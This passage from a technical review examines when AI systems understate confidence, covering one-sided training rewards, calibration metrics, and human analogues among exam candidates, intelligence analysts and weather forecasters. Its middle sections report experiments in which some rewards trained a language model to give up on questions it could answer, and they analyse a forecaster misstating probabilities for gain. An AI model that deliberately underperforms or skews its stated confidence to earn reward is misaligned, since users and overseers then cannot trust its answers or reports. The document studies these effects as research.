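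The same formula gives a rough idea of when Allikivi and colleagues' caution is justified. A lower bound with a 1% chance of being too high is the best choice if each point of overestimation does 99 times as much harm as a point of underestimation. If the ratio is only 5 to 1, the best number to report is near the 17th percentile of the plausible values, much closer to the best estimate. As long as underestimation does some harm, the best number to report rises towards the truth as evidence accumulates.

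Yang and Bi turn this into a method called MetaCal. It trains 100 versions of a model on random resamples of the data, ranks their 100 estimates for each case, and picks the 84th when underprediction is five times as costly. It then trains a final model to predict these values. On five public datasets, including breast cancer diagnoses and loan defaults, MetaCal reduced the average cost of miscalibration by 20% to 30% compared with an uncalibrated decision tree. With a different type of model, it reduced the cost on four datasets but doubled it on the loan defaults. The spread of the 100 estimates only approximates the real uncertainty, and when the approximation is poor, the chosen estimate is too high or too low.

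Developers can also build unequal penalties into training. *UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) trains a guardrail, a small model that flags unsafe requests and actions by AI systems. The training penalizes confidence above a target more than confidence below it, but only when the difference exceeds a tolerance. The target for each case is the average probability that the model assigns to the correct label when the same case appears in other formats, such as a conversation or a log of an AI agent's actions.

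On three tests with unfamiliar formats, this penalty lowered the calibration error from 0.25–0.38 to 0.06–0.10. It also raised the share of cases that the guardrail could decide without review from 34–42% to 73–78%. Penalizing overconfidence more heavily evidently needn't make a system refer more cases for review. However, Pham and colleagues compared their penalty only with no such penalty, not with an equal penalty on overconfidence and underconfidence, so the asymmetry may have contributed nothing to the improvement.

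A more selective approach lowers confidence only in predictions that seem likely to be wrong. In *Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration*, Gharoun, Khorshidi and colleagues (2025) identify an image classifier's likely errors by comparing each new image with similar ones. They calibrate the apparently correct predictions as usual and move the confidence in the others towards an even split among the possible labels. With ten labels, moving halfway turns a confidence of 0.9 into 0.5. They report fewer confident errors than with ordinary calibration. However, the lowered confidences are no longer accurate probabilities, which matters to anyone who wants to use those predictions instead of sending them for review.

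### What keeps the bound tight

A stated probability of zero is never an overestimate, so always stating zero would score perfectly on Allikivi and colleagues' main measure, the share of bounds that exceed the truth. They dismiss this solution as "trivial, but useless". In the risk-level model, a user who trusts it takes no risk and loses nothing.

The method avoids zero because it reports the highest probability that the record rules out, not just any safe number. A reward that only penalized overclaiming would not require the highest such number, so a model trained on it could learn to claim very little. Another advantage of post-hoc caution is that the developer chooses the formula and knows how cautious it is.

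More evidence makes the bound tighter. In the medicines example, the model was right on 388 of the 400 answers it gave at 0.97 confidence. With that record as the only evidence, the 99% lower bound is about 0.94. The pharmacist, who needs 0.95, would look up all 400 answers and lose the 160 units that relying on them would have gained. With ten times as many cases and the same success rate, the bound would be about 0.96, and the pharmacist would rely on the answers. Deliberate underconfidence therefore loses little value for a system with many thousands of relevant test cases, but much more for one with a few hundred.

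The quality of the original scores matters too. *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (2026) argues that, with guaranteed limits on error rates, calibration affects which combinations of coverage and risk a developer can reach.

Allikivi and colleagues found in their experiments that even a tight bound can lower the average outcome. Suppose the car's software gives every road a 0.99 probability of being clear, and the road is clear 100% of the time by day and 98% of the time by night. If the car makes equally many trips by day and by night, 0.99 is perfectly calibrated. With k = 2, a car that acts on this number averages 49.5 by day and −0.5 by night, or 24.5 overall. If the software gives 0.98 instead, the car averages 24.5 by day and 12.0 by night, or about 18.3 overall. The lower number reduces the average gain by a quarter but turns the loss at night into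 a gain. That is a good trade if people on the road at night shouldn't be made worse off for the sake of faster trips by day.

Lowering estimates can improve the average result when they aren't calibrated. If the true probability is always 0.98 but the software estimates 0.97 half the time and 0.99 the other half, a car that acts on these estimates averages 5.1. Lowering every estimate by 0.01 raises the average to 10.4, but better calibration would help more, since an estimate of 0.98 every time would average 12.0. For a user who cares only about the average, lowering estimates is a substitute for calibration that the developer couldn't achieve. When estimates are calibrated, the case for lowering them applies only to users who care about the worst-off group or can't survive a bad result.

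### An honest estimate with a separate margin

The system could instead report both its best estimate and a lower bound, which would be 0.97 and 0.94 for the 400 answers about medicines. The student can ignore the bound, and the pharmacist can decide how much the shortage of evidence matters. Given only 0.94, neither can tell whether the model is likely to be wrong 6% of the time or has had too few tests. They also lose an advantage Flores and colleagues see in calibrated scores, which let users adjust just by moving the threshold when the consequences of errors change.

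Reporting only a low probability can lead to a reckless decision. *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* (2026) describes a system that assigns a probability of 0.4 to a statement being true and 0.233 to its being false, and leaves the rest unresolved. The true probability could then be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.767. Acting on the wrong side costs 100 and deferring costs 45. In the worst case, acting as if the statement is true has an expected cost of 60, and acting as if it is false has an expected cost of 76.7, so a cautious user defers. But a user who receives only the lower bound of 0.4 doesn't know that the probability could be as high as 0.767. This user would calculate an expected cost of 40 for acting as if the statement is false, and choose that over deferring.

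A lower bound on a probability is cautious only when every harmful decision comes from estimating too high. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) defends a heavier penalty for overconfidence with the example of a system that judges whether a plane can land safely. Underconfidence is the safer error while the plane can keep circling, but not when it is running out of fuel. Similarly, an estimate of cancer risk can inform decisions about both scans and surgery. A high estimate helps prevent missed scans but encourages needless surgery, and a low one does the reverse.

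A user who is given a range needs a rule for acting on it, and a rule that always prepares for the worst case can be as wasteful as a low estimate. The range also doesn't remove the need for accurate probabilities. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) develops a method for risk-averse users that outputs a set of possible outcomes and limits how often the set misses the true one. That limit holds even if the model is inaccurate, but the quality of the user's decisions still depends on the model's probabilities.

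The single lower bound makes most sense for a machine such as the self-driving car's speed controller, which accepts one number, is put at risk by errors in only one direction, and can draw on plenty of test data. Even there, the developer can record the best estimate for other uses. A general-purpose language model, whose users make different decisions from the same answer, rarely meets these conditions.

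## Do one-sided objectives reward underclaiming?

Under cautious calibration, the developer calculates how far to lower each confidence number. A developer could instead train the model with a reward that penalizes overclaiming, and let it learn how cautious to be. Depending on the reward formula, the model scores highest by claiming nothing, by understating its confidence by a predictable amount, or by reporting its confidence honestly.

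An incentive is only one possible cause of underclaiming. A model's numbers can also be too low because training was noisy and ended before they became accurate. Neither requires an intention to mislead, since training just makes higher-scoring responses more common.

### Penalties for overclaiming alone

Suppose a wrong answer given with confidence c gets a penalty of c² and a correct answer gets none. If the chance of being correct is p, the average penalty is (1 − p)c². For an answer with a 90% chance of being correct, the average penalty is 0.081 for stating 0.9, 0.025 for stating 0.5 and zero for stating 0. Stating 0 gives the lowest average penalty for every p below 1, so a model that always states 0 gets a perfect score.

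Rewarding correct answers doesn't remove the incentive to underclaim. If each correct answer earns one point, the average reward is p − (1 − p)c², where p is the probability that the answer is correct and c is the stated confidence. The model now has a reason to find the best answer it can, but it still maximizes its reward by stating zero confidence.

Abstention works a little differently. If an error loses one point and nothing else is scored, a model with probability p of being right loses 1 − p points on average by answering and none by abstaining, so it should decline even a question it has a 99% chance of getting right. Adding a point for each correct answer does help here, because it turns the penalty into the threshold rule with t = 0.5.

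A test that scores answers in groups can also be one-sided. For example, it might group answers by stated confidence and penalize the model only if the share of correct answers in a group falls below that confidence. Over a very large number of answers, an honest model and a model that always states zero confidence both get perfect scores. Over a small number, the honest model can be penalized because bad luck pushes its accuracy below its stated confidence. Stating lower confidence reduces this penalty. With ten answers that each have a 90% chance of being correct, the average shortfall is 0.035 if the model states 0.9, 0.008 if it states 0.8 and 0.001 if it states 0.7.

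### Heavier penalties for wrong answers

A milder approach keeps the Brier penalty for correct answers and multiplies the penalty for wrong ones by some number a. The average penalty is

p(1 − c)² + a(1 − p)c².

It is lowest where its slope is zero, which means that p(1 − c) = a(1 − p)c. Rearranging gives

c/(1 − c) = (1/a) · p/(1 − p).

The fraction p/(1 − p) is the odds of being correct, so the odds in the best report are the true odds divided by a. An answer with an 80% chance of being correct has odds of 4 to 1. With a = 4, the model should report odds of 1 to 1, or a probability of 0.5.

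| True chance of being correct | Best report, a = 2 | Best report, a = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| 0.6 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

The reports keep the answers in the right order, and a reader who knows a can recover the true odds by multiplying the stated odds by a. A threshold the developer sets by testing on held-out questions would also work as before.

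A reader who takes the stated confidence literally will underestimate how often the model is right. In the medicines example, with a = 4, the model would state about 0.89 for the answers that are right 97% of the time and 0.5 for those right 80% of the time. The pharmacist would look up everything, and the student would rely only on the most confident answers.

### Heavier weights in a proper rule

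Placing more weight on high thresholds also penalizes confident errors heavily, but reporting one's true confidence is still the best strategy, because misstating it can only increase the average penalty.

Suppose thresholds above 0.8 have a weight of 10 and all others a weight of 1. If an answer has a 70% chance of being correct, stating 0.9 adds 0.155 to the average penalty, nearly eight times the 0.02 added by stating 0.5, though both are off by 0.2. The model still minimizes its average penalty by stating 0.7. The heavy weights also penalize underclaiming when the model is nearly certain. If an answer has a 95% chance of being correct, stating 0.8 adds about 0.11.

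Understating confidence does not change the model's reward where the weight is zero, as it was below 0.8 in the reward that counted only higher thresholds.

### When giving up pays

A model can underclaim by understating its confidence, but also by failing questions it could have got right. Tan and colleagues work out which rewards give it an incentive to do the latter. They write the reward at confidence c as f(c) for a correct answer and g(c) for a wrong one, and they place three conditions on the pair.

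- Raising the stated confidence never lowers the reward for a correct answer or raises the reward for a wrong one.
- At each true chance p, the two slopes balance, so that p · f′(p) + (1 − p) · g′(p) = 0. Together with the first condition, this makes honesty optimal.
- At confidence close to zero, a correct answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

The balance condition explains why a penalty on wrong answers alone fails. If f is flat, g must also be flat to satisfy the condition, and then confidence doesn't affect the reward.

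The condition about confidence near zero concerns the incentive for effort. An honest model with a chance p of success gets an average reward of p · f(p) + (1 − p) · g(p). When the slopes balance, this average changes at a rate of f(p) − g(p) as p increases, so greater ability raises the average reward as long as the reward for correct answers exceeds the reward for wrong ones. The gap between these two rewards never shrinks as confidence rises, so if it isn't negative near zero, it isn't negative at any higher confidence.

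The RLCR reward just meets this condition, because a correct answer and a wrong one both earn zero at zero confidence. If the developer doubles the Brier penalty but still gives one point for a correct answer, a correct answer at zero confidence earns 1 − 2 = −1 and a wrong one earns 0. The average reward for an honest model is then

c − 2c(1 − c) = c(2c − 1),

which is negative whenever c is below 0.5. A nonsense answer with zero confidence earns zero, so on any question that the model has less than a 50% chance of getting right, it does better to give up.

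| Chance of being correct | Average reward, single penalty | Average reward, doubled penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.08 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.72 |

If the developer doubles only the penalty for wrong answers, the model will understate its confidence but still be rewarded for trying. Doubling the whole Brier penalty instead keeps its confidence calibrated but rewards it for giving up on hard questions.

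Some developers might want a model to give up on such questions. If the Brier penalty is multiplied by k, where k is above 1, trying has a higher expected reward than giving up only when the chance of success is above 1 − 1/k. The reward therefore works like an abstention threshold of 50% for k = 2 and 75% for k = 4. Tan and colleagues leave open whether a model that lacks the necessary information should say so or offer a low-confidence guess. The incentive is a fault if the developer wanted the model's best attempt and chose the multiplier for another reason, such as better calibration.

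### Models that learned to give up

Tan and colleagues tested these predictions mainly on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an openly available model with three billion parameters. They first trained it briefly on its own reformatted answers so it would follow the required layout. They then ran reinforcement learning for 500 steps, with 64 questions per step and eight responses per question. The model stated its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. In the final test, it answered each question 16 times.

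One dataset was a modified HotpotQA, much like the one Damani and colleagues used. Easy questions kept both necessary sources, medium questions kept one, and hard questions kept neither. The table shows accuracy after training with six rewards.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus the Brier penalty (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
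| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness minus a logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Correctness minus about a fifth of the logarithmic penalty | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% |
| Brier penalty alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The doubled penalty cut accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. This fits the theory, since the model's chance of being right is more likely to be below 50% on a hard question. The full logarithmic penalty reduced accuracy more, which also fits, because it makes giving up worthwhile below about 65%. A fifth of that penalty did not reduce accuracy. At that size, giving up would be worthwhile only at confidence levels below the lowest one the model could state.

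When the rewards gave the model an incentive to fail, it sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0 at the end of training. The Brier penalty alone produced the same collapse as in Damani and colleagues' experiment, this time on all four datasets.

The doubled penalty had very different effects on the other datasets. On DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, accuracy fell to almost zero from between 39% and 53%, depending on difficulty. On BigMath, another mathematics set, accuracy hardly changed. Even on hard problems, it was 32.3% with correctness only and 31.9% with the doubled penalty. The model must have had less than a 50% chance on many of those problems, so in theory it should have given up on them.

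The researchers don't explain this difference, but the average success rate may be part of the reason. With correctness-only training, the model got about two thirds of the questions right on BigMath and the original HotpotQA, but fewer than half on the modified HotpotQA. The doubled penalty did little harm on the first two. If a model learns mainly whether trying is worthwhile on average, it would keep trying on those two datasets. Missing sources are also detectable in the modified HotpotQA, which may have helped the model give up selectively, while a mathematics problem has no such obvious sign of difficulty. These explanations are guesses based on only four datasets.

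Tan and colleagues describe the model as choosing to answer harder problems incorrectly. The accuracy figures support a weaker claim, that training made failed attempts more common where they earned more reward. The figures don't show that the model worked out an answer and withheld it. A model could lose accuracy in the same way by learning to stop reasoning early when a problem looks hard.

### Rewards that lean towards caution

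Tan and colleagues also compare rewards that meet all their conditions but penalize overstating and understating confidence unequally. The reward described earlier, which gives c for a correct answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, penalizes overstating the most relative to understating. RLCR is in the middle of their range, and rewards that penalize understating more are at the other end.

Strictly speaking, a cautious reward doesn't give a model an incentive to understate its chance of success when its estimate of that chance is uncertain, although research has suggested that it does. Suppose that, by the model's estimate, the chance is equally likely to be 70% or 90%. The model will then be right 80% of the time on average, and any report will earn the same average reward as if the chance were known to be 80%, so the best report is still 80%.

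An unequal penalty can produce underclaiming in a model whose outputs are noisy, even though a model that can state exactly the number it intends does best by reporting the true chance. Suppose the true chance is 80%, but the model always states a number 0.1 above or below the one it aims for, equally often. Under the most cautious reward, it does best to aim for about 0.76, because high misses lose more reward than low ones. Under the RLCR reward, it should still aim for 0.8.

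The table shows how far average confidence was above or below accuracy on BigMath, in percentage points. The "easy" problems are roughly the third that another language model solved most often.

| Reward | All problems | Easy problems |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32 above | 4 above |
| Strong lean towards overconfidence | 18 above | 6 below |
| Milder lean towards overconfidence | 4 above | 15 below |
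| RLCR | 2 above | 9 below |
| Lean towards underconfidence | 4 below | 12 below |
| Strongest lean towards underconfidence | 1 above | 10 below |

The first two rewards left the model clearly overconfident. The order of the others is less convincing, because the most cautious reward produced slight overconfidence and the gaps of a few points could easily be noise. Accuracy was between 66% and 68% in every case.

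Underclaiming doesn't by itself show that a reward favors it. The model underclaimed on easy problems under every reward that scored confidence, including those that lean towards overconfidence. It solved about 95% of these problems, but its confidence didn't fully reflect how easy they were. A model that can't tell easy problems from hard ones well enough keeps its confidence too close to the middle, so it will underclaim on the easy ones whatever the reward favors.

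On DeepMath, the most cautious reward lowered accuracy from 53% to 33% on easy problems and from 42% to 29% on hard ones, while the RLCR reward lowered it by about two points on each. The model can't have gained reward by giving up, since the most cautious reward meets all the conditions. One possible cause is its unlimited penalty for confident errors, which could make training unstable. Another is that it offers less for partial success. An honest model with a 30% chance of being correct averages a reward of 0.05 under it and 0.09 under RLCR, so the model has less incentive to keep trying on hard problems.

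### A forecaster with something to gain

So far, the model's only objective has been its score. A company that supplies forecasts may also want to influence what people do with them. *Persuasive Calibration* (Feng and Tang, 2025) examines how such a forecaster would misstate probabilities if it had to keep its average calibration error within a fixed limit. The paper assumes users take every forecast at face value.

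Suppose a company earns a fee whenever a user relies on its model's answer, and users rely on answers with a stated confidence of at least 80%. The model gives 500 answers with a 90% chance of being correct and 500 with a 60% chance. If the company reports these chances honestly, users rely on only the first 500.

The company can do better without any calibration error by labeling the 500 strong answers and 250 of the weak ones "0.8". Users then rely on 750 answers, of which 450 + 150 = 600, or exactly 80%, are correct. If the company is also allowed an average calibration error of 0.02, it can add another 100 weak answers to the group. Users then rely on 850 answers, of which 77.6% are correct.

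For a user with a threshold of 0.8, a correct answer gains 1 unit and a wrong one loses 4. Honest reporting would gain users 250 units, the calibrated mixture would gain them nothing, and the final version would lose them 100. Most of the harm comes from hiding which answers are strong, and a calibration test doesn't penalize that.

Feng and Tang analyse the general problem in the same two steps, starting with a perfectly calibrated forecast and then using up the error budget. If the forecaster's gain depends only on how the user responds to the forecast, it gains the most from forecasts that are too high at the top of the scale, too low at the bottom and accurate in the middle. It uses up the budget at the extremes because a given misstatement gains it the most there.

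If the scale measures the chance of an event, a forecast that is too low at the bottom of the scale overclaims, as with the engine that was unlikely to fail. But if the scale measures confidence in an answer, stating 5% instead of 10% underclaims. A company that also sells advice from human experts might gain from this, because users who distrust the model's answer may pay for a second opinion. An ordinary calibration budget limits how far the company can understate the model's confidence, but a one-sided budget doesn't, because understatement uses none of it.

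Feng and Tang point out that neural networks often show a similar pattern, and suggest treating the network's training objective as the forecaster's gain. The resemblance is weak evidence for this explanation, because a network that overfits its training examples will also give forecasts that are too extreme, without any gain from persuading anyone.

### Exam candidates

People face similar incentives on exams with negative marking. In a common version, each multiple-choice question has five options, a correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong one loses a quarter of a point. A blind guess then earns nothing on average, the same as skipping. A candidate who can rule out one option gains an average of 1/4 − 3/4 × 1/4, or about 0.06 points, by guessing among the rest. The rule therefore doesn't reward candidates for skipping questions they know anything useful about.

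Many people skip such questions anyway. Baldiga (2014), in *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, gave 406 participants from the Boston area practice history questions from an American college admissions test and varied whether wrong answers lost marks. Every participant answered every question when there was no penalty, but women answered significantly fewer than men when there was one, although the two groups did not differ in their knowledge of the material or their confidence. Participants who skipped questions scored significantly lower than others with the same knowledge.

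Attitudes to risk explained less than half of the difference in skipping between men and women. This gap did not change when Baldiga made it more obvious that the test was an evaluation. Some of the skipping therefore remains unexplained, but neither ignorance nor low confidence seems to account for it.

Larger studies suggest that the pattern also appears outside the laboratory, though it varies. Iriberri and Rey Biel's *Brave Boys and Play-it-Safe Girls* used about 10,000 mathematics tests in which wrong answers earned nothing and half of the questions gave a point for a blank answer. Girls left more of those questions blank than boys did. In Turkish college admissions tests, Atwater and Saygin (2020) found that women skipped more questions than men in quantitative tracks. Díez-Rituerto, Gardeazabal and colleagues' *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess Revisited* found differences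 that varied among highly trained candidates in a professional exam.

Test designers can't infer a candidate's confidence from an abstention alone, because two people with the same knowledge and confidence can respond differently to the same penalty. Training could likewise cause two language models to abstain at different rates for reasons unrelated to what they know.

### Intelligence analysts

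Forecasters whose mistakes have serious consequences may understate their confidence even when nobody scores them. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, examined 1,514 forecasts by 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government between 2005 and 2011. The analysts assigned each forecast one of nine probabilities between 0 and 1 in internal versions of their reports. Outside experts later coded the outcomes.

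The analysts favored the correct outcome in 94% of forecasts, but their probabilities were too close to 50% by an average of 7.6 points. The median understatement was 10.6 points for harder forecasts and 4.4 for easier ones. It was 7.1 points for forecasts that mattered more to policy makers and 4.4 for those that mattered less.

Mandel and Barnes attribute this to a professional norm of caution. Analysts must defend their judgments to managers and sceptical officials, and a confident mistake on an important question can hurt them. The analysts rarely gave probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6, where a forecast is least informative, so the pattern doesn't look like simple evasion.

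Easy questions could also explain the underconfidence, since people tend to be underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones. But the underconfidence was larger on hard forecasts, which counts against this explanation. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, also found underconfidence in 2,013 forecasts expressed in words such as "likely". It found no evidence that the analysts did well mainly because their topics were easy.

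Teamwork is another possible cause of the underconfidence. Managers reviewed each forecast, and colleagues often contributed to it. Combining opinions tends to pull a forecast towards the middle even if nobody is being cautious. The study can't rule this out, because no comparable group of analysts worked under different pressures. Difficulty and importance together explained only about an eighth of the variation in underconfidence.

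Mandel and Barnes partly corrected the analysts' understatement by moving each forecast to a more extreme value on the same scale, for example from 75% to 90%. This reduced the typical gap between forecast and outcome frequency from 12.7 points to 4.6. They chose and tested the correction on the same forecasts, so it would probably work less well on new ones. They also warn that policy makers may already make such a correction in their heads, in which case the forecasts would be corrected twice.

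General warnings against overconfidence can also create underconfidence. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* objects that analysts' training draws attention to overconfidence and virtually ignores underconfidence. It predicts that such warnings will mainly make analysts more hesitant, without making their judgments more accurate. The warnings are the human counterpart of a one-sided objective, although the article presents their effect as a worry and not as an experimental result.

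### Rain forecasts

Commercial weather forecasts seem to be a clear case of deliberate caution. People who get soaked without warning are likely to complain more than people who carried an umbrella unnecessarily, so a forecasting company might exaggerate small chances of rain.

The numbers fit this story at first sight. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) compared about 169,000 forecasts for 42 American locations over 14 months with hourly rainfall records. When The Weather Channel forecast a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained only 5.5% of the time. The company was therefore 80% confident that it would stay dry when it should have been about 94% confident. Its near-term forecasts of a 40% to 90% chance of rain were well calibrated.

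Bickel and Kim worked with a meteorologist at the company and found a more mundane explanation. Human forecasters there changed the description of the weather, for instance from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and software adjusted the percentage to match. A modest change in wording could therefore raise a low percentage too far.

Another oddity points to the company's procedures. For the ninth day ahead, it forecast a 40% chance of rain 1,348 times and a 60% chance 2,306 times, but a 50% chance only 105 times. The weather itself would not produce such a gap. In a later paper, *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, Bickel, Floehr and Kim attribute the earlier results to the company's forecasting policies and tools.

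The role of the tools doesn't rule out caution as a partial cause of the bias. Choosing "isolated thunder" would have changed the percentage in the same way whether the forecaster was being cautious or thought it the most accurate description, so the published numbers can't be used to separate the two motives. People rarely adjusted forecasts for more than six days ahead, and those forecasts were worse overall, so the human forecasters added skill as well as the bias at low percentages.

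## Would the usual measurements reveal underclaiming?

Bickel and Kim found the bias in the rain forecasts by comparing each stated percentage with how often it rained. Many common measures of language models leave out this comparison, so a model can understate its confidence by half and still get the same score.

### What the risk-coverage curve leaves out

In the five-answer example, the model gave its answers with confidences of 0.95, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the third and fifth answers were wrong. If it halves every number, it states 0.475, 0.45, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.15. Lowering the threshold still accepts the answers in the same order, so the risk-coverage curve does not change, and the selective risk still goes from 0 to 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5.

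A user with a fixed threshold of 0.5, however, would get four answers from the original model, three of them correct, and none from the halved version. The mean Brier penalty also rises from 0.18 to 0.25, but overclaiming or knowing less about the subject could equally cause a rise of that size.

*Temperature scaling*, a standard correction for overconfidence, had this effect on a real model in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*. The model answered medical exam questions with stated confidences between 0.5 and 1, and far too many of its confident answers were wrong. Scaling compressed those confidences to between 0.50 and 0.62. A user who required a confidence of 0.75 would then have received no answers, but the risk-coverage curve did not change.

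A developer can again avoid this problem by setting the threshold on held-out questions. But a user who reads the numbers as probabilities learns very little from the curve, because neither uniform underclaiming nor uniform overclaiming changes it.

### The area under the curve

Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it (AURC), which is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage. A lower AURC is better. For the five answers, the AURC is (0 + 0 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 2/5)/5, or about 0.20.

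The average weights errors very unequally. With five answers, an error on the most confident one adds 1 to the first selective risk, 1/2 to the second, 1/3 to the third and so on, for a total of 2.28. An error on the least confident answer adds only 1/5. With 1,000 answers, an error on the most confident answer counts about 11 times as much as one in the middle of the confidence ranking.

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) argues that this weight is excessive. Suppose two models each get two of ten questions wrong. The first is wrong on its most and least confident answers, and the second on its fifth and sixth most confident. They rank their answers equally well: for each model, the correct answer has the higher confidence in half of all pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. But the AURC is 0.30 for the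 first model and 0.15 for the second.

Traub and colleagues found a worse case on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. One of two systems had both the higher accuracy and the better ranking, but the other had the better AURC. The more accurate system made 446 errors, and a few very confident ones accounted for most of the penalty in its score. Many of the pictures behind such errors were ambiguous or mislabeled, so AURC was partly measuring faults in the dataset.

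For a developer who fears confident errors, threshold weights in a proper scoring rule express that concern better than the extra weight does. The extra weight depends on an answer's rank, not its stated confidence, so the top answer would get it even if the model had stated only 0.3. Its size comes from dividing by a small number of answers and is unrelated to how much harm an error does.

The alternative that Traub and colleagues propose divides the number of wrong answers let through by the number of all questions, including those the system declined. For the five answers, this "generalized risk" is 0, 0, 1/5, 1/5 and 2/5. The area under its curve is called AUGRC, and it measures how often a question leads to an undetected error, averaged over all levels of coverage. It follows from two numbers:

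AUGRC = (1 − R) · A · (1 − A) + ½(1 − A)².

Here A is accuracy, and R is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. In the five-answer example, A is 0.6 and five of the six pairs are in the right order, so AUGRC is 1/6 × 0.24 + 0.08 = 0.12. The 0.08 would remain even with perfect ranking, because full coverage means accepting the wrong answers too. Both models with ten answers have an AUGRC of 0.10.

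Raising accuracy or improving the ranking always lowers AUGRC, which isn't true of AURC. Traub and colleagues compared 13 ways of scoring confidence on six image datasets, and switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of them.

AUGRC does not reveal underclaiming. Halving every confidence value leaves A and R unchanged, so the score stays at 0.12. Traub and colleagues intended this, because they regard the Brier score's sensitivity to calibration as a distraction when the aim is to compare rankings.

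### Training on the area

A measure that ignores the level of confidence may do little harm in a comparison of finished models, but a training reward built on it leaves the numbers without an anchor. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* describes such a reward. At each step, the model produces 32 responses to each of 48 questions, and a program ranks all 1,536 by their stated confidence. Each response gets the weight that AURC would give to an error at that rank. A correct response earns its weight, and a wrong one loses it. (AURC itself penalizes only errors. The researchers added the reward for correct responses because, without it, a confident correct answer would earn no more than a lucky guess.)

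If the five answers were the whole pool, their rewards would be 2.28, 1.28, −0.78, 0.45 and −0.20. Halving all the confidences would not change these rewards.

The model also doesn't maximize this reward by reporting its true confidence in a single response. A response with weight w and a chance p of being correct earns (2p − 1)w on average, so the model does best to rank it as high as it can when p is above one half and as low as it can when p is below one half. The model therefore has the same incentive to claim near-certainty for a response with a 60% chance of being correct as for one with a 95% chance.

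The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on the modified HotpotQA and tested it on the modified and original versions.

| Reward | AURC | Calibration error | Accuracy, most confident 10% of answers | Accuracy, most confident 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.56 | 0.56 | 45.5% | 41.8% |
| RLCR | 0.51 | 0.05 | 53.5% | 50.4% |
| Based on AURC | 0.44 | 0.24 | 66.0% | 57.2% |

The new reward produced the best ranking, but its calibration error was about five times that of RLCR. Mathematics showed a weaker version of the same pattern: the new reward had an AURC of 0.24 against 0.26 for RLCR, and a calibration error of 0.18 against 0.12.

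The published error doesn't show whether the model overclaimed or underclaimed, but other figures suggest that most of it was overclaiming. The model trained on the area had an average confidence of 0.89 on questions that all three trained models got right, and 0.52 on those that all three got wrong. A model with those averages overclaims overall unless it gets more than about 80% of its answers right, and this one was far below that. So the reward didn't produce underclaiming here. But a uniformly lower confidence scale would have earned the same reward, because the reward depends only on how the answers are ordered by confidence.

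The researchers also tested the HotpotQA-trained models on 1,273 medical exam questions, choosing a confidence threshold for each model that should give at least 75% accuracy. The model trained on the area met the target with 79% (30 of 38 answers correct), while RLCR reached 72% (13 of 18). The thresholds were so strict, and left so few answers, that the difference could easily be chance. The first model's threshold was a stated confidence of 100%, so about one in five of the answers it was completely certain of were wrong. It still met the target because the target concerned only the accuracy of the selected answers.

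### Errors with a direction

Ordinary calibration error averages the size of the gaps between confidence and accuracy but drops their sign, so it doesn't distinguish underclaiming from overclaiming. The obvious fix is to average the two separately.

If the calibrated model in the medicines example halves its confidences, it gives 400 answers at 0.485, 300 at 0.4 and 300 at 0.2. Each group is right twice as often as stated, so the average underclaiming is 0.4 × 0.485 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.2 ≈ 0.37, and the overclaiming is zero.

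Estimating these averages from real data is harder, because nobody knows the true accuracy at each stated confidence. Sorting the answers into groups doesn't solve this, because chance alone will make even a perfectly calibrated model look overconfident in some groups and underconfident in others.

*V-ECE* offers a way round this. It fits a correction to four fifths of the answers and uses it to judge whether each stated confidence in the remaining fifth is too high or too low. To estimate underclaiming, it takes the answers judged too low, adds up the outcome (1 or 0) minus the stated confidence, and divides by the total number of answers. It repeats this for the other fifths. Only the judged direction matters, so the correction can be quite crude. Wrong judgments lower the estimate on average, so a clear sign of underclaiming is fairly trustworthy, but a small estimate doesn't rule it out.

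The researchers tested the method on 176 yes-or-no classifiers, using simulated outcomes so they knew the true calibration error. The median estimate was 84% of the true value. Versions of the method overestimated the error in 13% to 34% of trials, compared with 69% to 98% for most methods that fit and measure on the same answers. The classifiers worked on tables of data and were not language models, and many were already well calibrated.

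*V-ECE* defines a forecast as overconfident if it gives too high a probability to whichever outcome it favors. This can mislead when the scale measures confidence in an answer. Suppose an answer is given 0.4 confidence but has a 0.8 chance of being right. The forecast gives "wrong" a 60% chance when the true chance is 20%, so the definition labels it overconfident, even though the stated confidence is too low. It would label the entire error of the halved medicines model the same way. Researchers should instead check whether the stated confidence is above or below the true chance of being right, which the method's mathematics also allows.

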